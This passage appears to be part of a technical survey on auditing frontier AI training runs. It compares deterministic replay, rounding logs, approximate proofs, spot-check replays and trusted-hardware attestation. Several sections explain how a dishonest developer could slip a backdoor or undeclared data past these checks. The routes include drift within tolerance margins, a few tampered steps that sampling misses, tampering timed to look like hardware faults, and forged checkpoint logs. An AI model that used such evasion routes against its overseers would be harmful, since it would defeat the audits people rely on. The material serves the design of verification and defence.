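Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, where many groups of threads add to the same gradients. Normally, each group adds its part as soon as it finishes, but the deterministic kernel makes the groups add in a fixed order. This made the backward pass of attention 23–82% slower, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. Matrix products contributed only about 0.8% to the overall slowdown.

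An 8.2% slowdown would add five and a half days to a 67-day run like Llama 3's. That would be a modest delay for a repeatable run, but the figure comes from eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. Large runs often use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix products among the GPUs in a server. Those GPUs must then add their partial results in every layer, in an operation called an allreduce.

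On this hardware, the fast built-in allreduce within a server stopped being repeatable above 128 megabytes. The two settings that were repeatable lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth, making transfers take about three and nine times as long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at one point that the faster of these settings could add 6–10% to the time of a training step. Elsewhere they expect little effect, because GPUs can compute while data are in transit, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this in a full run. They propose writing a custom allreduce that adds numbers in a fixed order. Sums between servers were repeatable at every size they tried, but they used only two servers, and Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs would fill about 2,000.

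This kind of determinism also requires the auditor to use the same type of chip as the developer, even to repeat a step years later. The circuits in Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add and round differently. The declaration would have to specify the GPU model, the software versions, the kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results.

### Recording the rounding decisions

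Srivastava and colleagues (2024) designed a method to let an auditor use a different GPU from the trainer's. The trainer computes each layer in 64 bits and then rounds the results to 32. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding nearly always removes them. It can fail to do so when a value is close to halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so the trainer records whether it rounded those values up or down.

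Suppose a result must be rounded to either 10 or 11. The trainer's GPU computes 10.5001 and rounds up to 11, while the auditor's computes 10.4999 and would round down to 10. The log records that the trainer rounded up, so the auditor does too, and the two runs stay identical.

But the auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 9.9999 and the auditor gets 10.0001, both round to 10, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. Copying "up" would turn the auditor's 10.0001 into 11. The trainer therefore marks values far from a halfway point with a code that means "ignore".

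The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a 23-million-parameter image network, from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is a bigger problem. Each GPT-2 step covered just 512 tokens but produced about 92 million log entries, which took up 18 to 20 megabytes after compression. The auditor needed only about 21 of those entries, but nobody knew in advance which ones. At the same rate per token, the log for Llama 3's training data would fill about 550 petabytes, and a larger model computes far more intermediate values per token than GPT-2 does.

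The logs also let the trainer choose among slightly different models that would all pass. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values near a halfway point and choose how to round each one, so n such values give it 2ⁿ models to pick from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the correct data and settings. They also found that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than reordering the data did. They regard the effect of deliberately chosen rounding as an open question and leave training on many GPUs to future work.

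### One order for every GPU

Gensyn, a company that lets customers train models on other people's GPUs, tried to avoid both the logs and the dependence on one chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), co-written by its researchers, describes RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions in software.

Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets a GPU compute many entries at once without affecting the result. Within each entry, it adds the products one at a time, in order. It also replaces functions such as the exponential, which may vary between chips. Any GPU that follows the same rounding standard should then produce the same bits.

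The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. Multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer on one GPU and 60–70% longer on another. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Training DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 312% longer on the A100. Smaller matrices have fewer entries to compute at once, so more of the GPU sits idle. Even a 67% increase would lengthen Llama 3's training run from 67 days to 112.

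RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU in these tests. Frontier runs multiply 16-bit numbers on thousands of GPUs, and Arun and colleagues note that chips follow the rounding standard less consistently in 16 bits. Gensyn has since packaged RepOps for reproducible inference, as Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), from Microsoft Research, takes a similar approach. It also requires correct rounding, meaning each operation must return the representable number closest to the exact answer, so every chip has only one permitted result.

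### Accepting a near match

An auditor could instead accept any result close enough to its own. The margin has to be wide enough to allow for rounding errors in an honest run, but a cheat can then make changes that stay within it.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate margin for each operation in a model, and was tested on inference. One way to set the margin is to calculate the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard allows. This never rejects honest work, but it is very loose because it assumes that all the errors have the same sign. In a sum of 16,384 terms, such errors would add up to roughly 128 times as much as errors with random signs. The other way is to run the operation on several types of GPU and measure how much the results differ. For language models, the measured margins were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

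Yao and colleagues then searched for small changes that would alter a model's output while staying within the margins. With worst-case margins, up to 2.4% of their attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. None succeeded against the measured margins, even when the researchers made them three times wider. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that in lower-precision bfloat16 inference, honest rounding errors were often as large as a change that could manipulate the output. Switching to 32 bits reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, making them clearly smaller than such a change.

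The same experiments were more encouraging about training. Even in bfloat16, planting a backdoor required changing the weights by far more than the rounding error from recomputing a stretch of training. However, this compares the entire attack with the error in a single stretch, and a patient cheat could spread the change over many stretches.

Suppose the auditor lets each weight differ from the recomputed value by up to 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step, a thousandth of the change that AdamW typically makes at Llama 3's peak learning rate. Honest rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel. But a developer who pushed one weight in the same direction at every step could move it by 0.09 over 1.15 million steps, more than the size of most weights in a large language model. Ordinary training would probably undo some of this, and steering a model with such small pushes might be difficult, but every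 step would pass, however many the auditor checked. A smaller tolerance would limit the damage, but if it were smaller than the honest rounding error, the auditor would reject honest runs.

### Sumcheck with a margin of error

Proof systems could also allow a margin of error. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts sumcheck so that the verifier accepts when the two sides of each check are nearly equal. The prover can then work with approximate numbers instead of translating them into a finite field.

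In ordinary sumcheck, a false claim stays false unless the verifier happens to pick one of a few unlucky points. With a margin, a cheating prover can also try to pass by gradually shrinking its error. Suppose it claims a sum that is too high by 1. It can send a line that is too high by x at each point x, because the errors at 0 and 1 add up to 1, as the check requires. If the verifier picks x = 0.1, the prover enters the next round with a claim that is wrong by only 0.1. After enough rounds, the error may be small enough to pass.

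Bitan and colleagues proved that an error is unlikely to shrink very far, so the protocol still catches large errors, but the errors it can rule out are enormous compared with the margin in each check. For a sum of about a billion terms, their proof guarantees at least a 50% chance of catching a false claim whose error is 2¹¹¹ times the margin. Lowering the chance of a miss to one in a billion raises that factor to 2²²⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so the GPU's ordinary results are far too imprecise. The prover would have to redo the sums with more digits, although it could still use fast floating-point hardware.

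Their protocol checks a single sum. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026), Das, Gupta and colleagues extended it to whole circuits, in the style of the GKR protocol. They use complex numbers and keep every random point at distance 1 from zero, where they can bound how far an error shrinks. They set the margins by working backward from the input layer, so that a large error in the output can't go undetected.

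Das and colleagues show that a certain number of extra digits is sufficient, but that number grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, which is a drawback for training because it is a deep computation. They also give a zero-knowledge version, but its messages grow almost in proportion to the hidden input, which for a training step includes all the weights. Polynomial commitments are the usual way to keep messages short, but Bitan and colleagues left open how to build one that stays secure when the values are approximate.

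### When the hardware is wrong

Even deterministic software can't guarantee a repeatable run, because chips occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. These errors vary widely in size. Flipping the last bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large would probably disrupt the training and be noticed, but a small one can pass into the weights undetected.

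Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 events in a run of around 10⁷ GPU-hours. Their estimate relies on two studies from 2021, before the H100 existed, so the rate on current chips could be quite different.

If a faulty chip corrupts a step, an honest developer commits to the wrong result. Repeating the step on a working chip gives the right result, so the developer can neither reproduce its committed result nor prove that the step was correct.

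If each hardware fault spoiled a different step, between 100 and 1,000 of Llama 3's 1.15 million training steps would be wrong. An auditor who checked 460 random steps would find at least one of them between 4% and 33% of the time. Rejecting a run after one failure would therefore punish many honest developers. But if the auditor excused occasional failures as hardware faults, a developer could pass off deliberate changes, such as training some steps on undeclared data, as faults too.

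A developer with a deterministic run could repeat steps to look for faults and report any mismatch before the audit, but repeating every step would double the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for statistical patterns instead. Real faults should occur at random or follow known causes, such as heat or a failing row of memory, while tampering should serve some purpose. Nobody has yet built such a test, which would first require good data on how current chips fail. A developer with the same data could time its tampering to look like real faults.

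## Can the auditor re-run a sample of the steps instead?

Repeating a training step takes about as much computation as the original step, while proving it would take at least 70 times as much, even at the rate FlashProve reached for inference. Replaying 460 of the 1.15 million steps in a run like Llama 3's would use 0.04% of the original compute. If the run cost $100 million, the replay would cost about $40,000, and 128 GPUs running as efficiently as Meta's could finish it in four days. But whoever repeats a step needs the real weights and batch, which the auditor must not see, and a sample this small would leave nearly all the steps unchecked.

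### Replaying a log of checkpoints

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two users in mind. One was a company that wants to show it trained a model that someone else has stolen. The other was a model owner who sends training work to machines it doesn't trust. In both cases, the prover saves checkpoints during training and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier later picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and measures how far its own result lies from the recorded one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log in compact form:

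d(wₜ₊₁, g(wₜ, Bₜ)) ≤ ε

Here g is the training procedure, d is a distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will attribute to hardware. Suppose a model has two weights, ε is 0.001, and the verifier's replay gives 0.4801 and −0.17. If the logged weights are 0.48 and −0.17, the distance is 0.0001 and the verifier accepts them. If they are 0.51 and −0.13, the distance is about 0.05 and the verifier rejects them.

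The security argument is that forging a log saves no work. A thief who has only the finished weights could try to build a log backward, by working out which earlier weights would have led to them, but Jia and colleagues' analysis found that this takes at least as much work as training. Later researchers nevertheless produced false logs that passed the check with less work than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026).

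The argument also applies better to a thief than to a dishonest developer. Jia and colleagues assume that the forger doesn't know the real run's random choices, such as its seeds and batch order. A developer forging its own log knows all of them. It may also be willing to spend more than honest training would cost, like the opponent Shavit describes.

### Looking for recently seen data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. In the paper's version, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance. The verifier then relies on temporary overfitting, which means that a model predicts a text unusually well for a short while after training on it.

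Say a model's loss on a batch is 2.9 before it trains on the batch, 2.6 just afterwards, and 2.8 some time later. A verifier with the checkpoints can look for that dip. If the log lists the batch as just trained on but the dip is missing, the log is probably false. The verifier only has to run the model, which takes less computation than repeating the training. Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

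The dip is evidence that the declared data was used in training, but it doesn't rule out the use of other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the memorisation check could not reliably detect added data. Su and colleagues tried a simplified ten-step version of the check, not the full protocol, against a provider that pushes each update toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check permits. The manipulation succeeded 86% of the time, as often as with no check.

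### Searching for the disputed step

A dispute protocol needs very little replay, provided that two parties have each done the whole training run. The client gives the same training task to two trainers and compares the hashes of their final weights. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, there must be a step where the trainers agree about the starting point and disagree about the result, because both began the run with the same weights.

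A referee can find such a step by repeatedly halving the run, a method that Arun and colleagues credit to Canetti and others. In a run of 100,000 steps, the referee first asks both trainers for their hash at step 50,000. If the hashes match, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each round halves the remaining steps, so only one is left after 17 rounds, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The referee then repeats that step to see which trainer was wrong. Llama 3's 1.15 million steps would take 21 rounds.

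Halving is easy for the referee but hard for the trainers, who must produce hashes from the middle of the run on demand. They can't save every checkpoint of a large model. If they recompute the missing ones, they re-run half the training, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to almost the entire run.

Verde, Gensyn's system, therefore requires more hashes in each round. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints per round, the trainers re-run a twentieth of the training, then a twentieth of that, for a total of about 5%. A search through 100,000 steps takes four rounds. With 100 checkpoints, the search takes three rounds and the trainers re-run about 1% of the training, but storage for a model with 8 billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

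Re-running even one training step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so Verde narrows the search again. Each trainer lists every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the trainers agree on the inputs but not on the output, and runs only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

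Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one trainer is honest. If every trainer cheats and their results differ, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result. If they agree beforehand on a wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. Comparing results also requires bit-exact arithmetic, which slows the computation.

If a developer suspects its cloud provider, it could hire a rival provider to repeat the run, at roughly double the cost. An auditor who suspects the developer would need an independent organisation to spend another $100 million repeating the run and to hold a full copy of the weights and data. The referee in Verde also has access to the training data.

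### A sketch of the weights at every step

Most replay schemes use a lot of time and storage for checkpoints. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, records a much smaller *sketch* of the weights at each step. The sketch consists of weighted sums of the weights, with multipliers chosen at random and then fixed.

If the sketch of a row of four weights is half their sum, changing any single weight changes the sketch. To hide a change, a cheat has to change at least two weights, for example by adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from another. With two different sums, the cheat has to change at least three. In general, l random sums require changes to at least l + 1 weights in the row, which gives a spot-check more chances to find one.

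The rest of the system works as follows:

1. Before each step, a checking program on the trainer's machine records the sketch, a hash of the optimiser's memory, and a hash of the batch.
2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new optimiser hash.
3. It hashes this record together with a secret value and uses the result as a random number. With a probability of 1%, it runs the step again and compares the sketch, the whole optimiser memory and one randomly chosen weight.
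4. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, with a key that it uses only once.

Nobody can rewrite record 500 without breaking the chain at record 501. The trainer must also commit to its claim about a step before it can find out whether the program will replay that step.

Liu and Sharma prove that if k steps are invalid and each passes with probability at most q, all of them pass with probability at most qᵏ. The size of q depends on the type of cheating. With an optimiser like AdamW, undeclared data would change the optimiser's memory, which the program compares in full, so q is 1 minus the replay rate, or 0.99. A trainer who uses undeclared data in 459 steps therefore has less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

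The bound is much weaker for a cheat that changes only the weights and leaves the sketch unchanged. The replay checks one weight at random, so it catches such a cheat only if that weight was altered. If the cheat changes 1% of the weights, an invalid step has up to a 99.99% chance of passing, and the bound guarantees 99% detection only after about 46,000 such steps. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, however, the sketch was hard to evade. They trained a 100-million-parameter model honestly, then tried to alter its behaviour without changing the published sketch. The sketch exposed every altered version they report.

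For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is far lower than that of any proof system, but the test was much smaller than a frontier run. Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters and was trained on 16,384 GPUs.

The low overhead depends on a strong assumption. The checking program runs on the trainer's machines, with its secret keys hidden in deliberately scrambled code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify that code. A zkVM could replace the assumption with a proof, but the 1.19 figure doesn't include that proof. Liu and Sharma didn't carry out a full security audit, though they had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to forge a record, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A frontier developer would have months, physical control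 of the machines, and probably better models.

The scheme also counts an abandoned run as a failure, so that a trainer can't keep restarting until it gets favorable random draws. Frontier runs break down often, so the scheme would need to make some allowance for breakdowns.

The verifier must receive the chain of records, the complete initial weights and optimiser memory, and the final weights, from which it computes the sketch itself. The training procedure can stay hidden behind a hash. A developer training from scratch can safely reveal the initial state by using a public seed, as Shavit proposed. But no developer of a closed model would hand over the final weights, and the system suits the academic and open-weight models that Liu and Sharma designed it for. The records also contain fingerprints of short stretches of the training text, which let a verifier check whether a known text was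 in the data. An auditor who isn't supposed to learn the data could use them to test guesses about it.

### Replays that allow for rounding

If the replay can't be bit-exact, the auditor needs a margin for small differences. OVIG, published by Su and colleagues in June 2026, sets that margin on gradients instead of weights. The provider saves its state only at the end of each interval, for example every 2,000 steps. To check an interval, a committee member replays it from the saved start, then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at the provider's. The member sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares several points, such as the median and the 90th percentile, with limits from honest runs on ten types of GPU. OVIG checks several points because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. In use, Su and colleagues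 triple the limits for safety.

When Su and colleagues attacked a 4-billion-parameter model, OVIG stopped every manipulation at intervals of both 1 step and 2,000 steps. A check based on the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, stopped them all at 1 step but none at 2,000. Longer intervals also need fewer saved states. In a simulated run of a million steps, lengthening the interval from 1 step to 2,000 reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

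With OVIG, a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the cost of training. The run fine-tuned only 25 million of the model's weights. The committee replayed 25 of its 500 intervals, so a provider who cheated in only one of the 500 would escape detection 95% of the time. OVIG compensates by requiring a deposit from the provider, which must rise from about $493 when 5% of the intervals are replayed to $2,436 when 1% are. The scheme also needs an honest majority on the committee.

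SciCheck, from November 2026, tests whether summary statistics would be enough for an auditor. The verifier trains a reference model and checks whether the submitted run's statistics, such as the size and spread of its gradients, look similar to the reference model's. The verifier also replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three small networks with up to 500,000 parameters. SciCheck scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, which reaches 1 when a test catches every cheat and rejects no honest run. It rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

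Nearly all of that success came from the replays. On every statistical test, cheats who skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copied statistics looked no more suspicious than honest trainers. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as repeating the training, mostly because of the reference model. The replays themselves took less than 1.5 seconds. For a frontier run, the statistical part would take more computing than the run itself and add little.

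### How a few altered steps escape

The spot-check formula for stored files also applies to training steps. It predicts that a cheat who skips 10% of a run has a 35% chance of escaping detection in ten replays. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, between 31% and 49% of such cheats escaped, depending on the network, and none escaped when they skipped half the run. But a cheat who tampered with only one segment would have a 1.5–12% chance of being caught.

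A frontier run has many more steps, so the odds for a small change are worse. For 1.15 million steps with 16 million tokens each:

| Altered steps | Tokens in those steps | Found by 460 replays | Found by replaying 1% of steps | Share of steps to replay for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 0.04% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 160 million | 0.4% | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 1.6 billion | 4% | 63% | 4.5% |
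| 1,000 | 16 billion | 33% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that a replay always recognises an altered step.

Sampling works well against a developer who needs to cheat often, for example to train on a large undeclared dataset, but planting a backdoor may take far fewer dishonest steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* cites an experiment that planted one with 1,401 poisoned examples, fewer than the roughly 2,000 sequences in a single Llama 3 batch. It isn't clear that a single update could plant a lasting backdoor, but even 100 tampered steps would be more likely than not to escape 460 replays. Replaying the honest steps that follow wouldn't expose the backdoor either, because they start from the tampered weights but are computed correctly, so they pass every check.

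One false step could also hide a great deal of computation. A developer could pause at a checkpoint, train for a month off the record, and log the result as one ordinary step. Random replays would almost certainly miss it, but the size of the change might reveal it, because a month of training would move many weights much further than a single step does. Proof-of-learning verifiers, as Arun and colleagues describe the method, replay the segments with the largest changes. An auditor could do this in addition to picking steps at random. The developer could divide the jump into thousands of small false steps, but then random replays would probably include one. Somebody the auditor trusts would still have to measure the changes, since the auditor can't see the weights.

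The auditor must also choose when to reveal its picks. If it waits until the run is over, the developer has to be able to produce any step. A Llama 3 checkpoint with AdamW's averages takes about 4.9 terabytes at 32 bits per number, so saving one at every step would take 5.6 exabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps reduces this to 5.6 petabytes, but someone must recompute about 500 steps on average to reach each pick. For 460 picks, that would be a fifth of the run.

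Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, learn which ones the verifier wants, and delete the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, a trainer that knows there will be only ten picks can cheat freely once it has seen the tenth. They suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past picks don't help the trainer predict future ones. Training Witnesses already picks steps this way.

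### Who can be trusted with the weights?

Since the auditor can't do the replay, somebody or something else has to.

The developer could re-run a sample of the steps without revealing anything new. This makes sense if the provider is the suspect, because the developer can replay the steps on other machines and compare the results. But it is nearly useless if the developer is the suspect, because the developer already knows which hash the auditor expects and can send it back without computing anything. Training Witnesses runs the replay on the trainer's machine, but the result is useful only because it relies on a program that the trainer supposedly can't alter.

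Baker and colleagues suggest using small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. The developer would bring the selected checkpoints and batches, both sides would inspect the machines and the replay program, and only a verdict would leave the building. For a run like Llama 3's, 128 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for one checkpoint and some working space. If the auditor wanted bit-exact results, the small cluster would have to add up gradients in the same order as the original 16,384 GPUs.

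Such a cluster protects the weights without requiring the auditor to trust the developer, which makes it the best fit for an audit where the developer and provider may be colluding. But Baker and colleagues list building these clusters as an open challenge. They also call for tests to detect code and data designed to evade a partial replay. The developer would also be moving its most valuable files to a place it doesn't fully control.

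*Trusting What You Cannot See*, from March 2026, describes a third arrangement, AFTUNE. The replay runs on the provider's premises inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator can't see into. The customer chooses what to check and receives only the result, so it never sees the weights. These environments are small (16 gigabytes in the tests), so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. During training, the provider saves whatever passes between blocks and sends the customer hashes of it. The trusted execution environment can then replay one block without loading the rest of the model.

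For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this recording made fine-tuning take 11–36% longer, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. The customer can catch more tampering by choosing which blocks to replay. If a provider poisoned 10% of the training examples, replaying a random fifth of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time. Replaying half as many, all chosen from the blocks that take in the training data, would catch it 98% of the time. A small change in an unpredictable place is still hard to find. If the provider tampered with a tenth of the weights at a single step, replaying half of all the blocks would still miss it half the time.

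Storage would be a problem at frontier scale. The 8-billion-parameter model needed at least 131 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, Llama 3's 1.9 billion sequences would need over 120 petabytes, even for a model that small. Memory would also be tight. Each of the 126 layers in Llama 3.1 405B has about 3.2 billion weights, which take up 39 gigabytes with AdamW's averages, so a 16-gigabyte protected area would have to process each layer in pieces. AFTUNE also assumes that the customer supplies the training data and can hash it. An auditor would have only the developer's commitment to the data and would have to rely on the protected processor to check each batch against it.

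## Can trusted hardware replace a mathematical proof?

AFTUNE puts only the replay inside a trusted execution environment. If the whole run took place in protected hardware, nobody would have to repeat it or prove it, because the chips could sign an attestation, a statement of which program they had run. Attestation works with the GPUs' ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the run needs neither integers nor bit-exact results, but the auditor has to trust the chips.

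### From power-on to certificate

A server starts by loading a series of programs, each of which starts the next. In a *measured boot*, the machine hashes each program before running it and mixes the hash into a protected register R:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(operating system))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(training program))

Software can add to the register but can't set it back without a restart. Changing one line of the operating system changes both R₂ and R₃. An auditor who knows the three approved hashes can work out what R₃ should be.

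The chip then signs a report that contains R₃. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that each chip has its own secret key and that the manufacturer certifies the chip's signing keys. The auditor checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. The auditor also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

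Next, the developer has to get its secrets into the machine. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the protected software generates a new key pair and puts the public key in the signed report. The developer checks the report and encrypts its files so that only the holder of the private key can read them. If the provider had started different software, the developer would see this in the report and send nothing.

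The GPUs need protection too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested servers where each GPU signs its own report and releases its session keys only after the reports pass verification. The hardware then encrypts all data sent between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs.

When training ends, the protected software could sign a certificate over

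(R₃, H(procedure), root(dataset), H(w₀), H(w_T))

where w₀ and w_T are the starting and final weights. If the dataset root and the procedure hash match the ones that the developer published beforehand, the certificate links the declaration to the finished model.

A frontier run would need many attestation reports. In a run like Llama 3's, about 2,000 servers would have to pass attestation before joining the job. After each breakdown, they would have to attest again, and the new certificate would have to start from the weights hash where the last one ended.

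### What the auditor learns, and whom it must trust

The auditor learns, without seeing the weights or data, that a program with a known hash turned the committed starting weights and data into the committed final weights. To know what the program does, the auditor has to inspect the source code, compile it, and get the same hash. Gloria Z points out that most software doesn't compile to an identical file every time. A developer that won't show its training code could run it in a sandbox, under a small public program that hashes the inputs and outputs. The auditor would then know which secret code ran, but not whether that code followed the declared procedure.

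Attestation can also miss settings that the program reads after boot. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its review of WhatsApp's protected AI system, stressed the danger of leaving such settings out of the measurement. In a training job, an unmeasured setting could point the program to a different dataset. Attestation doesn't check the arithmetic either, so a GPU with a silent hardware fault would receive the same certificate as a working one.

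Even with a complete measurement, the auditor has to trust that nobody has misused the manufacturer's certifying keys. Anyone who can use those keys can produce a valid report for any program, without owning a chip. The auditor also has to trust the firmware that takes the measurements and keeps other software out of the protected area, as well as whoever has physical custody of the machines, which in a cloud run is the provider.

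### The cost of encrypted links

Asad and Grunseid ran the same training jobs with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, known in the industry as confidential computing.

| Model | Arithmetic | Normal step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
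| 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 16-bit | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The matrix products ran as fast as before. If a $100 million run had the same 13% overhead, protection would cost $13 million, while proving every operation at FlashProve's rate would cost $7 billion or more.

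It may not hold, because nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low beyond one server. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Protected mode blocks this, so data for another server must go from the GPU to its processor, then to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption made the link between processor and GPU 15 to 19 times slower. The slowdown hardly matters on a single server, which uses the link mostly to load files, but the servers in a Llama 3 run would send gradients over it at every step. A new hardware standard, TDISP, should allow direct transfers inside the protected area once chips and drivers support it.

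An older study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives reason to worry about how protected training scales. Nvidia had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

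The GPUs in that test added up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, encrypting and authenticating at every hop. For n GPUs, that takes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU each time they add up a set of gradients. They sent GPT-2-XL's gradients in 142 sets per step, which comes to 1,704 operations per GPU with four GPUs and 3,976 with eight. The slowdown reached 81.8 times with eight GPUs. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the four-GPU slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

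These numbers are too pessimistic for current chips. The encryption ran as ordinary GPU programs, and GPT-2-XL processed only one text per GPU at a time, so the overhead was large relative to the useful work. But the number of operations would still grow with the size of the ring on newer chips. The 11–13% figure, though good evidence for eight GPUs, is weak evidence for 16,384.

### What the prototypes have certified

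Attestable Audits, from the University of Cambridge, certifies a test of a model instead of its training. The developer uploads encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads its test questions and code, which it may want to keep secret from the developer. The protected software runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score. A public log stores the statement, and users can later get evidence that the model answering them is the one that passed.

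Schnabl and colleagues built it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect CPUs but not GPUs. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on an unprotected CPU. An uncompressed version on a GPU ran at 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12. Moving from the GPU to an unprotected CPU raised the cost about 22 times, and adding the enclave roughly doubled it again. With protected GPUs, the researchers expect a total overhead of perhaps five times.

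One part of the design comes close to what a training audit needs. Before the test, the protected software can compress the developer's model and sign the hashes of the original and compressed versions, so outsiders can accept that the second was derived from the first. The same kind of signed statement could describe a training step, which also turns one set of weights into another.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security have certified some training with a system called AICert. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it works. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most servers that records what the machine has loaded. It records the software, the training procedure and the data, and ties them to the final weights in a signed certificate. The model can train on ordinary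 GPUs.

AICert handles only fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited it when it came out in July 2024. A Trusted Platform Module records the software but doesn't hide the weights from the machine's operator. The prototype used a virtual module supplied by the cloud provider, so its certificates offer little protection against a dishonest provider. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that no backdoor entered the model, but they list poisoned data as an unsolved problem. The certificate can show which data went in, but somebody still has to examine that data.

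### Rechecking ordinary GPUs

Many GPUs in use today have no protected mode, or an inefficient one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a protocol in which ordinary GPUs do the training and a protected processor checks a random sample of the steps. The protocol is for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its data. The trainer must cap (or "clip") each example's contribution to the gradient and add random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out.

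Each step goes as follows:

1. The GPU computes the clipped average gradient and commits to it.
2. The protected processor rejects the gradient if it is larger than the cap allows.
3. It draws a secret random number, which selects the step for checking with a probability of 10%.
4. It releases the seed for the noise, and both sides apply the same update to their own copies of the weights.
5. If it selected the step, it recomputes the gradient in the background while training continues.

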